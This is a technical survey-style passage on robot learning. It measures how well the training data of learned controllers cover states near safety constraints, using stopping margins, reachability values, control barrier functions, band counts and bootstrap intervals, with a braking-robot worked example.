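# Near-constraint states in the training data of learned robot controllers: measuring their coverage against boundary-focused tests

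## Learned controllers, safety constraints and the states they visit

A robot controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second. Engineers used to write most of these rules by hand. In a learned controller, an algorithm fits the rule to data, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network. Learned controllers tend to work best in situations that resemble those data. Robots also work under limits, such as a car having to stay on the road or an arm having to avoid the table beneath it. Situations just inside a limit are often rare in the data because the people who record the data tend to stay well away from the limits, yet a small mistake does the most harm in these situations. One way to measure how thinly the data cover them is to build a test that concentrates on them and compare how often they occur in the test and in the data. This comparison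 has no settled name or protocol. It draws on control theory, statistics, robot testing and offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed log of past behaviour).

### Where the training data come from

A robot's state, written x, is the list of quantities, such as position, heading and speed, that determine how it will move given its future commands. An action, written u, is one command. Machine-learning researchers call the controller a policy. Some policies serve as one component of a conventional planning system, while others map sensor readings directly to commands. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that the safety of the second kind depends on how well the policy generalises from its training scenarios to the place where it is used, unless engineers add a separate safety mechanism.

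Any learning algorithm needs a signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that a human expert can supply this signal by showing the robot how to do the task or by scoring what the robot does.

Imitation learning trains a controller on recorded demonstrations. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer logs the state and the action at every step. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state. For *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) moved a leader device by hand while a robot arm copied it. They recorded camera images, joint angles and the commanded motion, with 200 demonstrations for each task and training set. The states in such a dataset depend on the demonstrator's habits.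 If the arm never passed close to an obstacle, the dataset has no example of what to do there.

In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulation of it runs under the current policy, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. One run from start to finish is called a rollout. Some algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation, collect new rollouts for every update and then discard them. Others store past steps (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw random batches from it. The buffer mixes steps from many earlier versions of the policy, including poor ones that caused collisions. Because the buffer normally has a fixed size and overwrites its oldest entries, the early collisions may no longer be in the data by the end of training.

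Training data can also come from a world model, a learned model of the environment that generates trajectories. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that the policy can carry that model's biases into deployment even when it no longer uses the model. Counts of states in such a training set should therefore separate those the world model generated from those a robot or a trusted simulator produced.

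Recording costs also skew the dataset toward cheaper states, whichever method is used. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) deliberately reproduces this imbalance in its experiments. Recording near a physical limit is expensive partly because the robot may break.

### The closed loop

A learned controller's actions affect which states it encounters next, whereas an image classifier's errors do not affect which photograph comes next. The controller reads the state and outputs an action, the action moves the robot, and the sensors measure the robot's new position at the next step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) bases its account of autonomy on this cycle, called See-Think-Act. The weights normally stay fixed during execution, and *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) distinguishes between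 new observations changing the next action and retraining the network. A robot that enters unfamiliar states must therefore recover using what it learned in training.

Suppose a person repeatedly demonstrates driving a robot down the middle of a corridor. The cloned policy copies this almost perfectly, but at one point it steers a degree too far to the left. A second later the robot is ten centimetres off centre, where the demonstrator never drove. The policy still produces an action there, but no training example shows which action is right. If that action is also slightly wrong, the robot moves further off centre. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, describe this mechanism for robot arms, where small prediction or execution errors drive the robot toward states that the demonstrations cover poorly.

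The state visitation distribution describes how often each state occurs, either in a dataset or when a given controller runs in a given environment. It can be used to compare the states in the training data with those the robot encounters. Because position and speed vary continuously, the probability of any one exact state is zero, so the useful quantity is the share of time steps that fall in a set of states. If a delivery robot logs 10,000 steps in a day and spends 200 of them within 20 centimetres of a wall, that region's share is 2 per cent. A different controller in the same building, or the same controller in a narrower building, would give a different share.

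Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it meets in use, when the correct answer for each input stays the same. Robot learning papers use the term for more than one comparison. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning* compares the recorded dataset with the states the expert would visit in the long run, so a poorly sampled log counts as shifted even before anyone trains a policy on it. Huang and colleagues compare the demonstrations with the states the robot visits once their system is running. A dataset can match the expert's long-run states and still miss states the robot visits, because an expert who never drifts off course doesn't demonstrate how to recover.

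### Constraint margins and safe sets

A constraint margin is a function h that assigns each state x a number h(x), which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a gripper above a table, h can be the gripper's height above the surface. For a gripper near an obstacle of arbitrary shape, Huang and colleagues fit one ellipsoid around the gripper and another around the obstacle, then compute h from the separation between the ellipsoids.

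A positive margin means only that the robot satisfies the constraint now. Derajić gives the example of a vehicle several metres from a wall but moving too fast for braking or steering to prevent a crash. Its margin, measured as distance, is well above zero, but its state is unrecoverable, meaning that no permitted action can prevent a later violation. Roboticists also call such states inevitable collision states.

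A safe set excludes states that satisfy the constraint now but from which the robot cannot avoid violating it later. The standard definition appears in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of safe control. A set of states is safe if every state in it satisfies the constraint and if, from each of them, some permitted sequence of commands keeps the robot inside the set from then on. The tutorial's example is a small car on a race track that must stay between the track edges, hold its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s and turn no faster than 60 degrees per second. A car five centimetres from the edge, pointing straight at it at 1.5 m/s, meets all of these conditions but belongs to no safe set, because no permitted commands can keep it on the track.

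The literature uses the letter h inconsistently. In the tutorial, the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form a safe set in the full sense just given, whereas Derajić writes c(x) for the bare constraint and reserves h for the stronger function. The difference matters in practice because the states that count as close to the limit depend on whether closeness is measured by plain distance or by a margin that already subtracts the room needed for braking.

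### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback policy that keeps the robot in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. On a powered wheelchair, for example, the filter passes the user's joystick command through unchanged when the chair is far from a staircase, but cuts the speed near the top step, however hard the user pushes. A crude filter switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, which can make the motion jerky if the controller keeps pushing the robot back to that edge. The more common design for learned controllers replaces an unsafe action with the nearest action that passes the filter's safety check.

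"Judges safe" needs a test that a computer can run at every step, and a control barrier function provides one. It consists of a constraint margin together with a limit on how fast that margin may shrink. In symbols, the filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that action and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ. Take the gripper above the table, suppose that the controller commands its vertical speed directly, and set γ to 0.5 per second. At a height of 40 centimetres the gripper may descend at up to 20 centimetres per second; at 10 centimetres it may descend at up to 5; at the surface it may not descend at all. The rule lets the robot approach its limit but slows the approach as the room runs out.

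The main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference on the method, is that if h satisfies the mathematical conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the robot inside the set permanently. The conditions are demanding. In every state the robot reaches, some action within its motors' limits must satisfy the inequality, and the set must contain no failure state. Height above a table meets the first condition because the controller sets the speed directly. Derajić explains that distance alone is generally not enough for a robot whose motors control acceleration, because a command changes the speed before it changes the distance. When no action satisfies the inequality, engineers often let the filter break it at a penalty, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

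A filter changes which states the robot visits but leaves the training data unchanged. Huang and colleagues saw this with two vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm motions. Their ordinary demonstrations included obstacles, but never in the robot's way. In the evaluation, an obstacle blocked the direct path in every episode. Without a filter, both models hit it in all 20 runs of each task. With a filter, the collisions stopped, but one model, π0.5, finished each task in 5 per cent of runs, down from 30 and 45 per cent. The completion rate of the other, GR00T N1.5, fell from 70 to 40 per cent on one task and changed little on the other, from 35 to 40 per cent.

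They explain that the filter pushed the arm around the obstacle into positions that the demonstrations hardly covered, where the network's output became unreliable. The training data, and not only the filter, must account for much of the difficulty, because the same filter gave higher success in all four combinations when they trained on an equal number of demonstrations along more varied paths. Still, they infer the shift from success rates. They define the two visitation distributions and prove a result about the distance between them, but they report no estimate of either one.

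### A braking robot and its three distributions

A much simpler example is a robot driving in a straight line toward a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall in metres and its speed v toward the wall in metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². The constraint is that d must not fall below zero, and since the robot cannot steer, it has to stop before the wall. The example assumes that the brakes act at once, the floor never gets slippery, and the sensors report d and v exactly, none of which would hold on a real machine. A learned controller reads d and v and outputs an acceleration, which may be negative. Derajić uses the same system, with an unspecified braking limit, to show that a robot can be clear of an obstacle but already unable to avoid hitting it.

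The training distribution of this robot is the distribution of states in its demonstrations or replay buffer. If the data came from a human driver who always braked early, the robot is moving slowly with plenty of room to stop in most entries, and moving fast with barely enough room in very few. The training share of a set of states is the fraction of the data that falls in it.

A boundary-focused test produces a second distribution of states. An engineer picks starting distances and speeds that leave the robot little room to spare, lets the finished controller drive, and records every step. The test share of a set of states is the fraction of recorded steps that fall in it. Near the limit, this share is high by design, even if customers never operate the robot that way.

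The deployment distribution describes the states the controller meets in real use. It might resemble the training data on most days but look more like the test when someone starts the robot closer to the wall than usual. Nobody knows it exactly beforehand. It depends on the controller, the surroundings and any filter between them, so Huang and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to match the data to it directly.

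Huang and colleagues put a blocking obstacle in every episode of what they call deployment, which makes it a boundary-focused test as this report uses the term. On an ordinary kitchen table, something would block the path only some of the time. Their figures show how the arm performs when it has to go around an obstacle, but not how often it would have to. Likewise, the kind of crash seen in the braking robot's test may happen rarely in a warehouse, or every week, depending on how people use the machine.

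The same controller runs in the test and in the warehouse, with whatever small errors it has left after training. Far from the wall, braking slightly late or too weakly does no harm, but close to the wall the same error ends in a collision. The question is therefore whether training covered the states where a small error breaks the constraint.

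## Choosing which states count as near the constraint

Counting the states where a small error breaks the constraint requires a rule for which logged states to include. The simplest rule is a band, which includes every safe state within a chosen width of the limit, according to a chosen measure of closeness. Both choices can change the result. The measure might be the distance to the obstacle, that distance minus the room the robot needs to stop, a safety value learned by a neural network, or a score for how much harm a small action error does from that state.

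### Distance and stopping room

Plain distance needs only a sensor reading, and for some robots it is the right measure. Derajić's example is a wheeled robot whose command sets its speed directly. Among fixed obstacles, it can stop at any free position, so every collision-free state is safe. This is no longer true in his experiments with obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, because an obstacle can hit a robot that has stopped or that reacts too late.

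The braking robot cannot halt at once. If it slows at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop and moves at an average speed of v/2 while it does so. It therefore needs v²/(2a) metres, and its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a).

With a = 2 m/s² and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. At a distance of 1.05 metres, its margin is 5 centimetres. At the same distance but a speed of 0.2 m/s, it needs 1 centimetre to stop, so its margin is 1.04 metres. The table gives these and three other states, for a band 10 centimetres wide.

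| Distance to wall (m) | Speed toward wall (m/s) | Room needed to stop (m) | Margin h (m) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.04 | far from the limit |
| 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | in the band |
| 1.05 | 2.5 | 1.56 | −0.51 | unrecoverable |
| 2.30 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.05 | in the band |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | in the band |

The margin has a simple physical meaning: it is the distance from the wall at which the robot would come to rest if it braked fully from now on. Its rate of change is

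dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a),

where u is the commanded acceleration. Under full braking, u = −a and the margin stays constant. If the robot coasts, u = 0 and the margin shrinks at the robot's full speed. At 2 m/s, coasting for a twentieth of a second uses up 10 centimetres, which is enough to turn a margin of 5 centimetres into a certain collision.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the margin. A robot parked 5 centimetres from the wall has the same h as one approaching at 2 m/s from 1.05 metres, although a small error matters much less when the robot is standing still. Suppose a warehouse robot docks against a wall every night. Its log would contain thousands of parked steps inside the band and perhaps no hard braking from speed, so a single count over the band would make the data look adequate. Counting the steps separately for each speed range within the band avoids this.

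### Unrecoverable states

The state at 2.5 m/s and 1.05 metres is unrecoverable, but a count based on distance groups it with states from which the robot can still stop.

Suppose a robot coasts into a wall at 2 m/s while a computer logs its state 20 times a second, at distances of 1.05, 0.95, 0.85 metres and so on down to 0.05. The robot could still have stopped from only the first of these eleven states. If every state within 1.1 metres of the wall counts as near-constraint, all eleven are included. A replay buffer full of early crashes could then seem rich in experience near the limit, although most of those states were recorded too late for any action to help. The ten unrecoverable states are still useful, since a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from them that coasting at 1.05 metres leads to a collision. But they contain no example of a successful recovery, so they should be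 counted separately. In a test, a collision from an unrecoverable starting state is not evidence against the controller, because any controller would have collided.

For the braking robot, the curve d = v²/(2a) separates the two groups, and an analyst can compute it from the log. The same curve can guide the collection of new data along the limit. The result depends heavily on the deceleration a. On a wet floor where the robot can slow at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so the state with a margin of 5 centimetres becomes unrecoverable. A delay of a tenth of a second before the brakes act has a similar effect, because the robot travels another 20 centimetres. An analyst should therefore measure braking on the real machine and floor before sorting a log with this curve.

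Robots that steer, fly or move several joints rarely have such a formula. For them, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes a safety value V(x). For each state, this is the smallest constraint value the robot will meet in the future if it uses the best possible commands:

V(x) = max over command sequences of [ min over future time of c ],

where c is the plain constraint, such as distance to the nearest obstacle. States with a negative V are unrecoverable. For the braking robot, V is the same as h.

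In the standard method, as Derajić describes it, a computer lays a grid over the state space and gives each grid point its present constraint value. It then works backward in time. At each step it changes every value at the best rate the available commands allow, then lowers any value that exceeds the point's present constraint value, because the worst moment of a trajectory cannot be better than its first. It repeats this until the values settle.

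The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which typically limits the method to five or six variables. Even with five, the grid in the thesis had to be limited to seven points along each heading and speed axis. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen state variables, one position and one speed per joint, which is far too many for this method.

### Learned safety values and their errors

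A neural network can approximate V where a grid cannot. Derajić trained such networks for 15 simulated systems with between 2 and 13 state variables. The method subtracts the network's non-negative output from the plain constraint value. The learned margin therefore never exceeds the distance to the obstacle, so even a badly trained network never marks as safe a state that already breaks the constraint.

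The network can still underestimate the robot's stopping distance. If it estimates 0.9 metres from a speed of 2 m/s when the true distance is 1 metre, a robot 0.95 metres from the wall gets a margin of +0.05 metres instead of −0.05 metres.

To measure such errors, Derajić drew starting states both inside and outside the set that the network marked as safe, then simulated each system under commands derived from the learned margin. The false-safe rate is the fraction of starting states marked safe from which the system broke the constraint. He compared three ways of training the same network. The first used only the equation that V must satisfy. The second added example values found by sampling command sequences at random from the permitted range, and the third added values found by searching only among the most extreme commands. The table gives the false-safe rates for five of the systems,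 averaged over five training runs.

| System (number of state variables) | Equation only | Equation and random commands | Equation and extreme commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steered car (3) | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Pole balanced on a cart (4) | 88.14% | no state marked safe | 0.16% |
| Landing rocket (7) | 76.45% | 56.41% | 1.17% |
| Underwater vehicle (12) | 22.24% | 0.61% | 1.00% |
| Quadrotor drone (13) | 5.75% | 1.21% | 1.07% |

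Training on the equation alone is unreliable because a constant function also satisfies the equation if the constant is low enough, and training often settles on one. Random sampling fails because a system at the edge of its safe set usually needs sustained extreme commands, such as full braking, to stay safe, and random draws seldom produce them. The number of state variables does not predict the failures. Equation-only training failed even on the inverted pendulum, which has two.

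Searching among extreme commands kept the average false-safe rate below 1.2 per cent on all 15 systems. That is a good result for a safety filter, but it is weaker evidence for a band count because the rate covers all the states marked as safe. False-safe states probably cluster near the limit, where the true value is close to zero and a small error is enough to give the learned value the wrong sign. If a band held 5 per cent of the states marked as safe and contained all the false-safe ones, an overall rate of 1 per cent would mean that 20 per cent of the band was mislabelled. The rate also combines violations that no command could have prevented with those that occurred because the learned margin led to a poor command. The simulations ran for a limited time, so they missed any later violations.

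A network with a false-safe rate of zero can still put the band in the wrong place. On the inverted pendulum, the network trained with random commands had a rate of zero because it marked very few states as safe. The overlap between its safe set and the one from a grid (the states in both sets divided by the states in either) was only 34 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for training with extreme commands. A band just inside the limit learned from random commands would lie well away from the true limit, and most states near the true limit would count as unrecoverable.

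Training methods that make a network better at predicting the sign of the margin can distort its size. For a planner that avoids moving obstacles, Derajić added a penalty to the training objective that grows quickly when the predicted and true values have opposite signs. The overlap between the learned and computed safe sets rose from 0.967 to 0.975, but the penalty also pushes predictions away from zero. By his formula for the prediction that minimises the objective at a single state, with the weight used in his experiments, a true value of 0.10 metres has an ideal prediction of about 0.53. A real network need not reach that ideal, but if it did, the states with predicted margins within 10 centimetres of zero would all have true margins below 2 centimetres.

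Some learned signals cannot define a band inside the safe set. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) train a network to estimate future violations under the current controller. In its simplest form, the signal equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps before the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. The signal is zero for every state from which this controller never breaks the constraint, so it cannot rank those states by closeness to the constraint. The smoothed version they use in practice gives safe states small positive values, so they draw the boundary at a small positive threshold. In their emergency-braking example, the learned boundary followed the reference boundary over most of the state space.

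Before using a learned margin to sort training data, an analyst can sample states from the proposed band, run the best available recovery manoeuvre from each and record how many fail. This gives a false-safe rate for the band, where errors in the margin most affect the count of near-constraint states.

### State criticality

State criticality measures how much a small action error costs, whatever the distance to a limit. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define it for imitation learning as

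C(s) = max over δ of [ Q(s, u + δ) ] − Q(s, u).

Here s is the state, u is the expert's action, and δ is an error no larger than a fixed limit. Q is a learned estimate of how badly the task will end, and it rises as failure becomes more likely. A score near zero means no permitted error changes the outcome much.

To learn Q, they freeze the trained controller and train a second policy that adds small disturbances to its actions and is rewarded for making the task fail. They then score each recorded state by comparing Q for the expert's action with Q for the disturbed one. The score depends on the error budget, which is the size of disturbance allowed, just as a band count depends on the band's width. They allowed disturbances of 0.20 per axis in one simulated task and 0.005 in the others, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1.

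Ciftci and colleagues plotted the score along one demonstration in which a robot arm picks up a hammer and drives a nail. The score was highest just before the grasp, when the gripper was lining up with the handle and a small error could make the arm drop the hammer. The negative distance to the hammer also rose during the approach but stayed flat after the grasp, so it did not distinguish the later steps. Two measures based on the spread of Q over all possible actions peaked during contact but not during alignment. The comparison is qualitative and covers a single demonstration. It also concerns task failure, so a state can be highly critical even when the gripper is far from every safety limit.

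The idea carries over to constraints if the second policy is rewarded for breaking the constraint. Suppose the braking robot's permitted error is one twentieth of a second of coasting, followed by full braking. At 2 m/s, every recoverable state with a margin below 10 centimetres is critical. At 0.5 m/s the threshold is 2.5 centimetres, and a parked robot has no critical states. The range of critical margins therefore widens with speed, unlike a band of fixed width in h.

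Criticality also has two drawbacks for defining which states to count. In an unrecoverable state the robot fails whatever it does, so an action error changes nothing and the score falls to zero, as it does in the safest states. The score also depends on the frozen controller, so retraining can change which states count, whereas a fixed margin keeps the set the same from one training run to the next. Criticality is more useful for checking whether the chosen band includes the states where that particular controller is fragile.

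### How wide the band should be

The width of the band should depend on the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose the braking robot's controller sometimes reacts a tenth of a second late and sometimes brakes 10 per cent too weakly. At 2 m/s, the delay adds 20 centimetres to the stopping distance and the weak braking adds another 11, so together they can cause a collision whenever the margin is below about 31 centimetres. At 0.5 m/s, they add only about 6 centimetres in total. A width of 31 centimetres covers both speeds, but at the lower speed it includes many states in which the controller would easily avoid a collision. An analyst can deal with this by setting a separate width for each speed range.

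The sampling rate and errors in the margin both limit how narrow the band can usefully be. At 2 m/s and 20 readings a second, a coasting robot loses 10 centimetres of margin between readings, so it can cross a 5-centimetre band without being recorded in it. The model behind the margin also has errors. Derajić ran ten trials in which pedestrians deliberately crossed the path of a real delivery robot. The robot avoided all of them, but in the trial he shows in detail, the learned margin dipped slightly below zero as they passed. The possible causes he names are differences between the model and the real robot, errors in the estimated positions, and commands that stay constant between updates. To allow for such errors, he had trained the margin with the robot and pedestrians 5 centimetres larger in radius than they really were, so a slightly negative value did not mean a collision. If the band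 is narrower than the errors in the margin, noise will mostly determine which states fall inside it.

The count should use several band widths because no single width is reliable. For example, if a human driver always leaves at least 15 centimetres to spare, bands of 5 and 10 centimetres contain none of the driver's data, while a band of 20 centimetres might contain plenty. Someone who tried only the widest band would wrongly conclude that the training data cover the limit. Counting separate slices as well (0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 20 centimetres) shows where inside the band the data stop.

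He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, ran a sweep of this kind on controllers trained with proximal policy optimisation. Their limits were action limits, the largest and smallest commands that a simulated muscle or motor accepts, rather than state constraints. The training method often includes a bonus that keeps a controller's actions varied. They compared controllers trained with no bonus, with the bonus calculated before each command is squeezed into its permitted range, and with the bonus calculated afterwards. On a walking leg with 80 muscles, 71 per cent of commands were within 5 per cent of either end of the range when the bonus was calculated before the squeezing, compared with 30 per cent with no bonus and 19 per cent when it was calculated afterwards.

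They repeated the count on the same recorded states at margins of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent. The order of the three controllers stayed the same at all four margins, in all three training runs and on a second task with a simulated dog. A much smaller difference did not hold at every margin. At 5 per cent, random variation alone put 1.5 per cent of commands near a limit with no bonus and 2.4 per cent with the bonus calculated after squeezing. In one training run that order reversed at 1 and 2.5 per cent, so He and colleagues use the comparison only at the 5 per cent margin.

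Their count also shows why the unit of the width needs care. A fixed distance of 0.05 is 5 per cent of a muscle's range, which runs from 0 to 1, but only 2.5 per cent of a motor's range, which runs from −1 to 1. The share of motor commands near a limit was 9.5 per cent with the fixed distance and 10.1 per cent with a margin of 5 per cent of the range. This difference is small, but it could be larger for state constraints, where a band of 10 centimetres is a tenth of the width of a 1-metre passage but a hundredth of the width of a 10-metre hall.

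The sweep does not establish which widths suit a state constraint, because action limits differ from state constraints. A command at its limit is not a failure, and the braking robot should brake fully when it is close to the wall. A command also cannot exceed its limit, so an action limit has no unrecoverable states beside it. For a state constraint, changing the width must move only the inner edge of the band and keep the line at h = 0 fixed. Otherwise, a wider band would also include states from which no controller can recover, and the change in the count would mix their effect with that of the width.

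## Counting near-constraint visits in the training data

After choosing a margin and several band widths, an analyst can count the steps in the training data that fall within each band. Most mistakes come from counting the wrong data or from treating thousands of nearly identical steps as separate observations.

### Which data to count

For behaviour cloning, the training data are the demonstrations that the training program loaded. Engineers often trim recordings and delete failed attempts before loading them, and a deleted attempt may be the only one that came near a limit. Some training programs also sample one set of recordings more often than another, and the count should weight the recordings in the same way.

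In reinforcement learning, an analyst could count the steps from every rollout, only the steps left in the replay buffer at the end, or the steps weighted by how often the optimiser (the part of the algorithm that adjusts the network) drew them. These methods can give very different training shares. Suppose the braking robot trains for a million steps and is in the band on 8,000 of the first 100,000, while it is still crashing often, and on only 200 of the rest. The training share across all rollouts is 0.82 per cent. If the buffer keeps the latest 200,000 steps and 40 of them lie in the band, the share in the final buffer is 0.02 per cent.

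Weighting by draws changes the answer again. If the buffer is large enough to keep everything and the algorithm draws one random batch after each step, then by step T it has drawn the step recorded at time i about

batch size × ln(T/i)

times. With batches of 256 and a million steps of training, the optimiser uses a step recorded at time 10,000 about 1,180 times and one recorded at time 900,000 about 27 times. The weighted count comes closest to describing what shaped the controller. A network can lose what it learned early, however, so the count should also be split by training period. The training program has to log the draws as it makes them, because nobody can recover them from the final buffer. Proximal policy optimisation keeps no old rollouts, so there the program has to log the margins as the rollouts arrive.

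If a safety filter runs during training, an analyst who wants to count recoveries has to know which action the buffer holds. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes two options. The buffer can store the action the controller proposed, together with the next state that the filter's corrected action produced. If the algorithm can learn from another controller's data, the buffer can store the corrected action instead. The count of states is the same with both methods. But if the buffer stores proposed actions, it may pair "5 centimetres of margin" with "accelerate" and then show the robot slowing down, so it has no example of the controller's own braking.

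### Sorting the steps

The next task is to compute the margin at every recorded step and sort the steps by margin. *Learning to Nudge*, a 2026 paper on robots that push through clutter, does something similar in training. Its method picks out samples whose learned barrier value is within a chosen threshold of zero, on either side, and simulates them again to correct the learned boundary. Including both sides makes sense there because a learned boundary can be wrong in either direction. A coverage count should keep the sign of the margin so that unrecoverable states have their own row.

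The steps then need sorting by one or two other variables. For the braking robot, speed is the obvious choice. The table shows an invented dataset of 1,000 human-driven runs of 200 steps each. Each cell gives the number of steps and, in brackets, the number of different runs they came from.

| Margin h | Below 0.5 m/s | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | Above 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 cm | 9,000 (300) | 12 (4) | 0 (0) |
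| 5 to 10 cm | 1,400 (350) | 60 (15) | 6 (1) |
| 10 to 20 cm | 3,200 (420) | 400 (80) | 30 (6) |

A single count over the 10-centimetre band would give 10,478 steps, or 5.2 per cent of the data, but nearly all of them come from a robot that is docking or already parked. Only six were faster than 1.5 m/s, all in one run. A robot that brakes fully from 2.1 m/s produces six such readings in a row, all with the same margin, so the six steps in this cell are one manoeuvre. Run counts cannot be added across cells, because one run can pass through several.

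More variables would describe the situations better, but eight variables with five bins each make 390,625 cells, more than the 200,000 steps in this dataset. Sparse cells also weaken formal tests. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reviews an earlier attempt to test whether data match a prescribed distribution and reports that small or empty expected bins made the test less reliable.

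That paper also distinguishes two properties that the European aviation regulator, EASA, asks for. Data are complete if they cover the combinations of conditions in which the system should work, and representative if they follow the prescribed distribution over those conditions. The invented dataset might be perfectly representative of its warehouse, since the drivers there do brake early, and still be incomplete in the top right-hand corner of the table.

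### How uncertain the counts are

At 20 readings a second, the braking robot's speed changes by at most 0.1 metres per second between readings, so each reading adds almost no information to the one before. Standard uncertainty formulas assume independent observations, so they will make the count look far more precise than it is.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, demonstrated the problem in a related setting, estimating a controller's performance from logged data. They used the bootstrap to measure how far off such an estimate might be. This method repeatedly draws a new dataset at random from the original, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate each time to see how much it varies. On a small grid world called Cliff Walking, they compared drawing individual steps with drawing whole episodes. Drawing episodes gave errors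 that closely matched the true ones, which they obtained by simulation, while drawing steps gave an irregular and wrong distribution. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this result as the reason to resample whole trajectories, and proposes a method based on a learned model that can do better when data are limited.

Neither paper counts states near a limit, but the reasoning applies directly. To put an interval on a training share, the analyst draws 1,000 runs with replacement from the 1,000 recorded, recomputes the share, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results. For the cell with 30 steps from 6 runs, drawing individual steps gives a range of about 20 to 41 steps. If each run contributed five steps, drawing whole runs gives a range of about 10 to 55.

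The bootstrap is unreliable when a cell is empty or nearly so. If no run entered the cell, every resampled dataset also has none, and the interval shrinks to zero. It is better to calculate the limit directly. If a fraction p of all runs would enter the cell, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 0.003. With zero visits in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This is called the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3/n for any large n. In a warehouse that makes 10,000 runs a month, 0.3 per cent would be 30 runs. With one visit in 1,000 runs, the limit rises to about 0.47 per cent.

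Whole runs may not be independent either. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a long survey of safety practice for robots, point out that trials in one session share lighting, calibration and an operator. They use a standard correction for the effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. With 1,000 runs in 20 sessions of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 170, and the limit for an empty cell rises from 0.3 to about 1.8 per cent. The correlation is usually unknown, so resampling whole sessions is the safer course when there are enough of them. In reinforcement learning, all the episodes in a training run descend from the same random starting weights. An analyst who wants to say something about the training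 method, rather than about one finished controller, should repeat the count over several training runs.

### Why the counts are often low

Accidents are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would travel about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), which introduces a dataset of traffic accidents, notes that accidents and near-misses endanger people and are hard both to stage and to capture on real roads.

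People who record data also keep away from limits, and some stop recording before the robot reaches one. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a robot run and ends any trajectory that becomes unsafe. The person may act early, when a collision merely seems imminent, so the region the method learns to avoid reflects that person's caution. With a cautious observer, the data could contain no states from the last few centimetres before contact, even though the robot was heading straight for a collision.

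A safety filter leaves particular cells empty. The control barrier function described earlier slows the gripper as it nears the table, so data recorded with the filter running can contain many slow steps close to the surface but no fast ones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also start each training episode only from a state the filter can certify as safe, drawing at random until they find one. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction, so the controller learns to avoid places where the filter would intervene. Both changes help the controller learn faster, but they probably also reduce the amount of data near the constraint boundary.

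Many simulators end an episode at the first violation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), for example, ends each episode when the margin falls below zero or the robot collides. This removes most of the steps beyond the limit and keeps the steps leading up to it, but a fast approach may leave only one reading in the band.

The last cause is that a controller visits the band less often once it has learned to avoid obstacles, so the data it collects late in training contain few states in the band. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict critical events in simulations of a rocket landing and a two-legged walker. They collected the rocket data with a controller that was already well trained. In their data, ordinary steps outnumber critical ones by more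 than 10,000 to one.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng gave this problem its name and a mathematical form. Training a network means estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, by averaging over a sample of data. Call each data point's contribution X. Suppose that only a small fraction ρ of the data is safety-critical and that the contributions of all the other data cancel out on average. The average over all the data then has the same expected value as an average that replaces every ordinary contribution with zero. The two averages differ in their noise. Under one further assumption, Liu and Feng prove that

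variance using all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical data.

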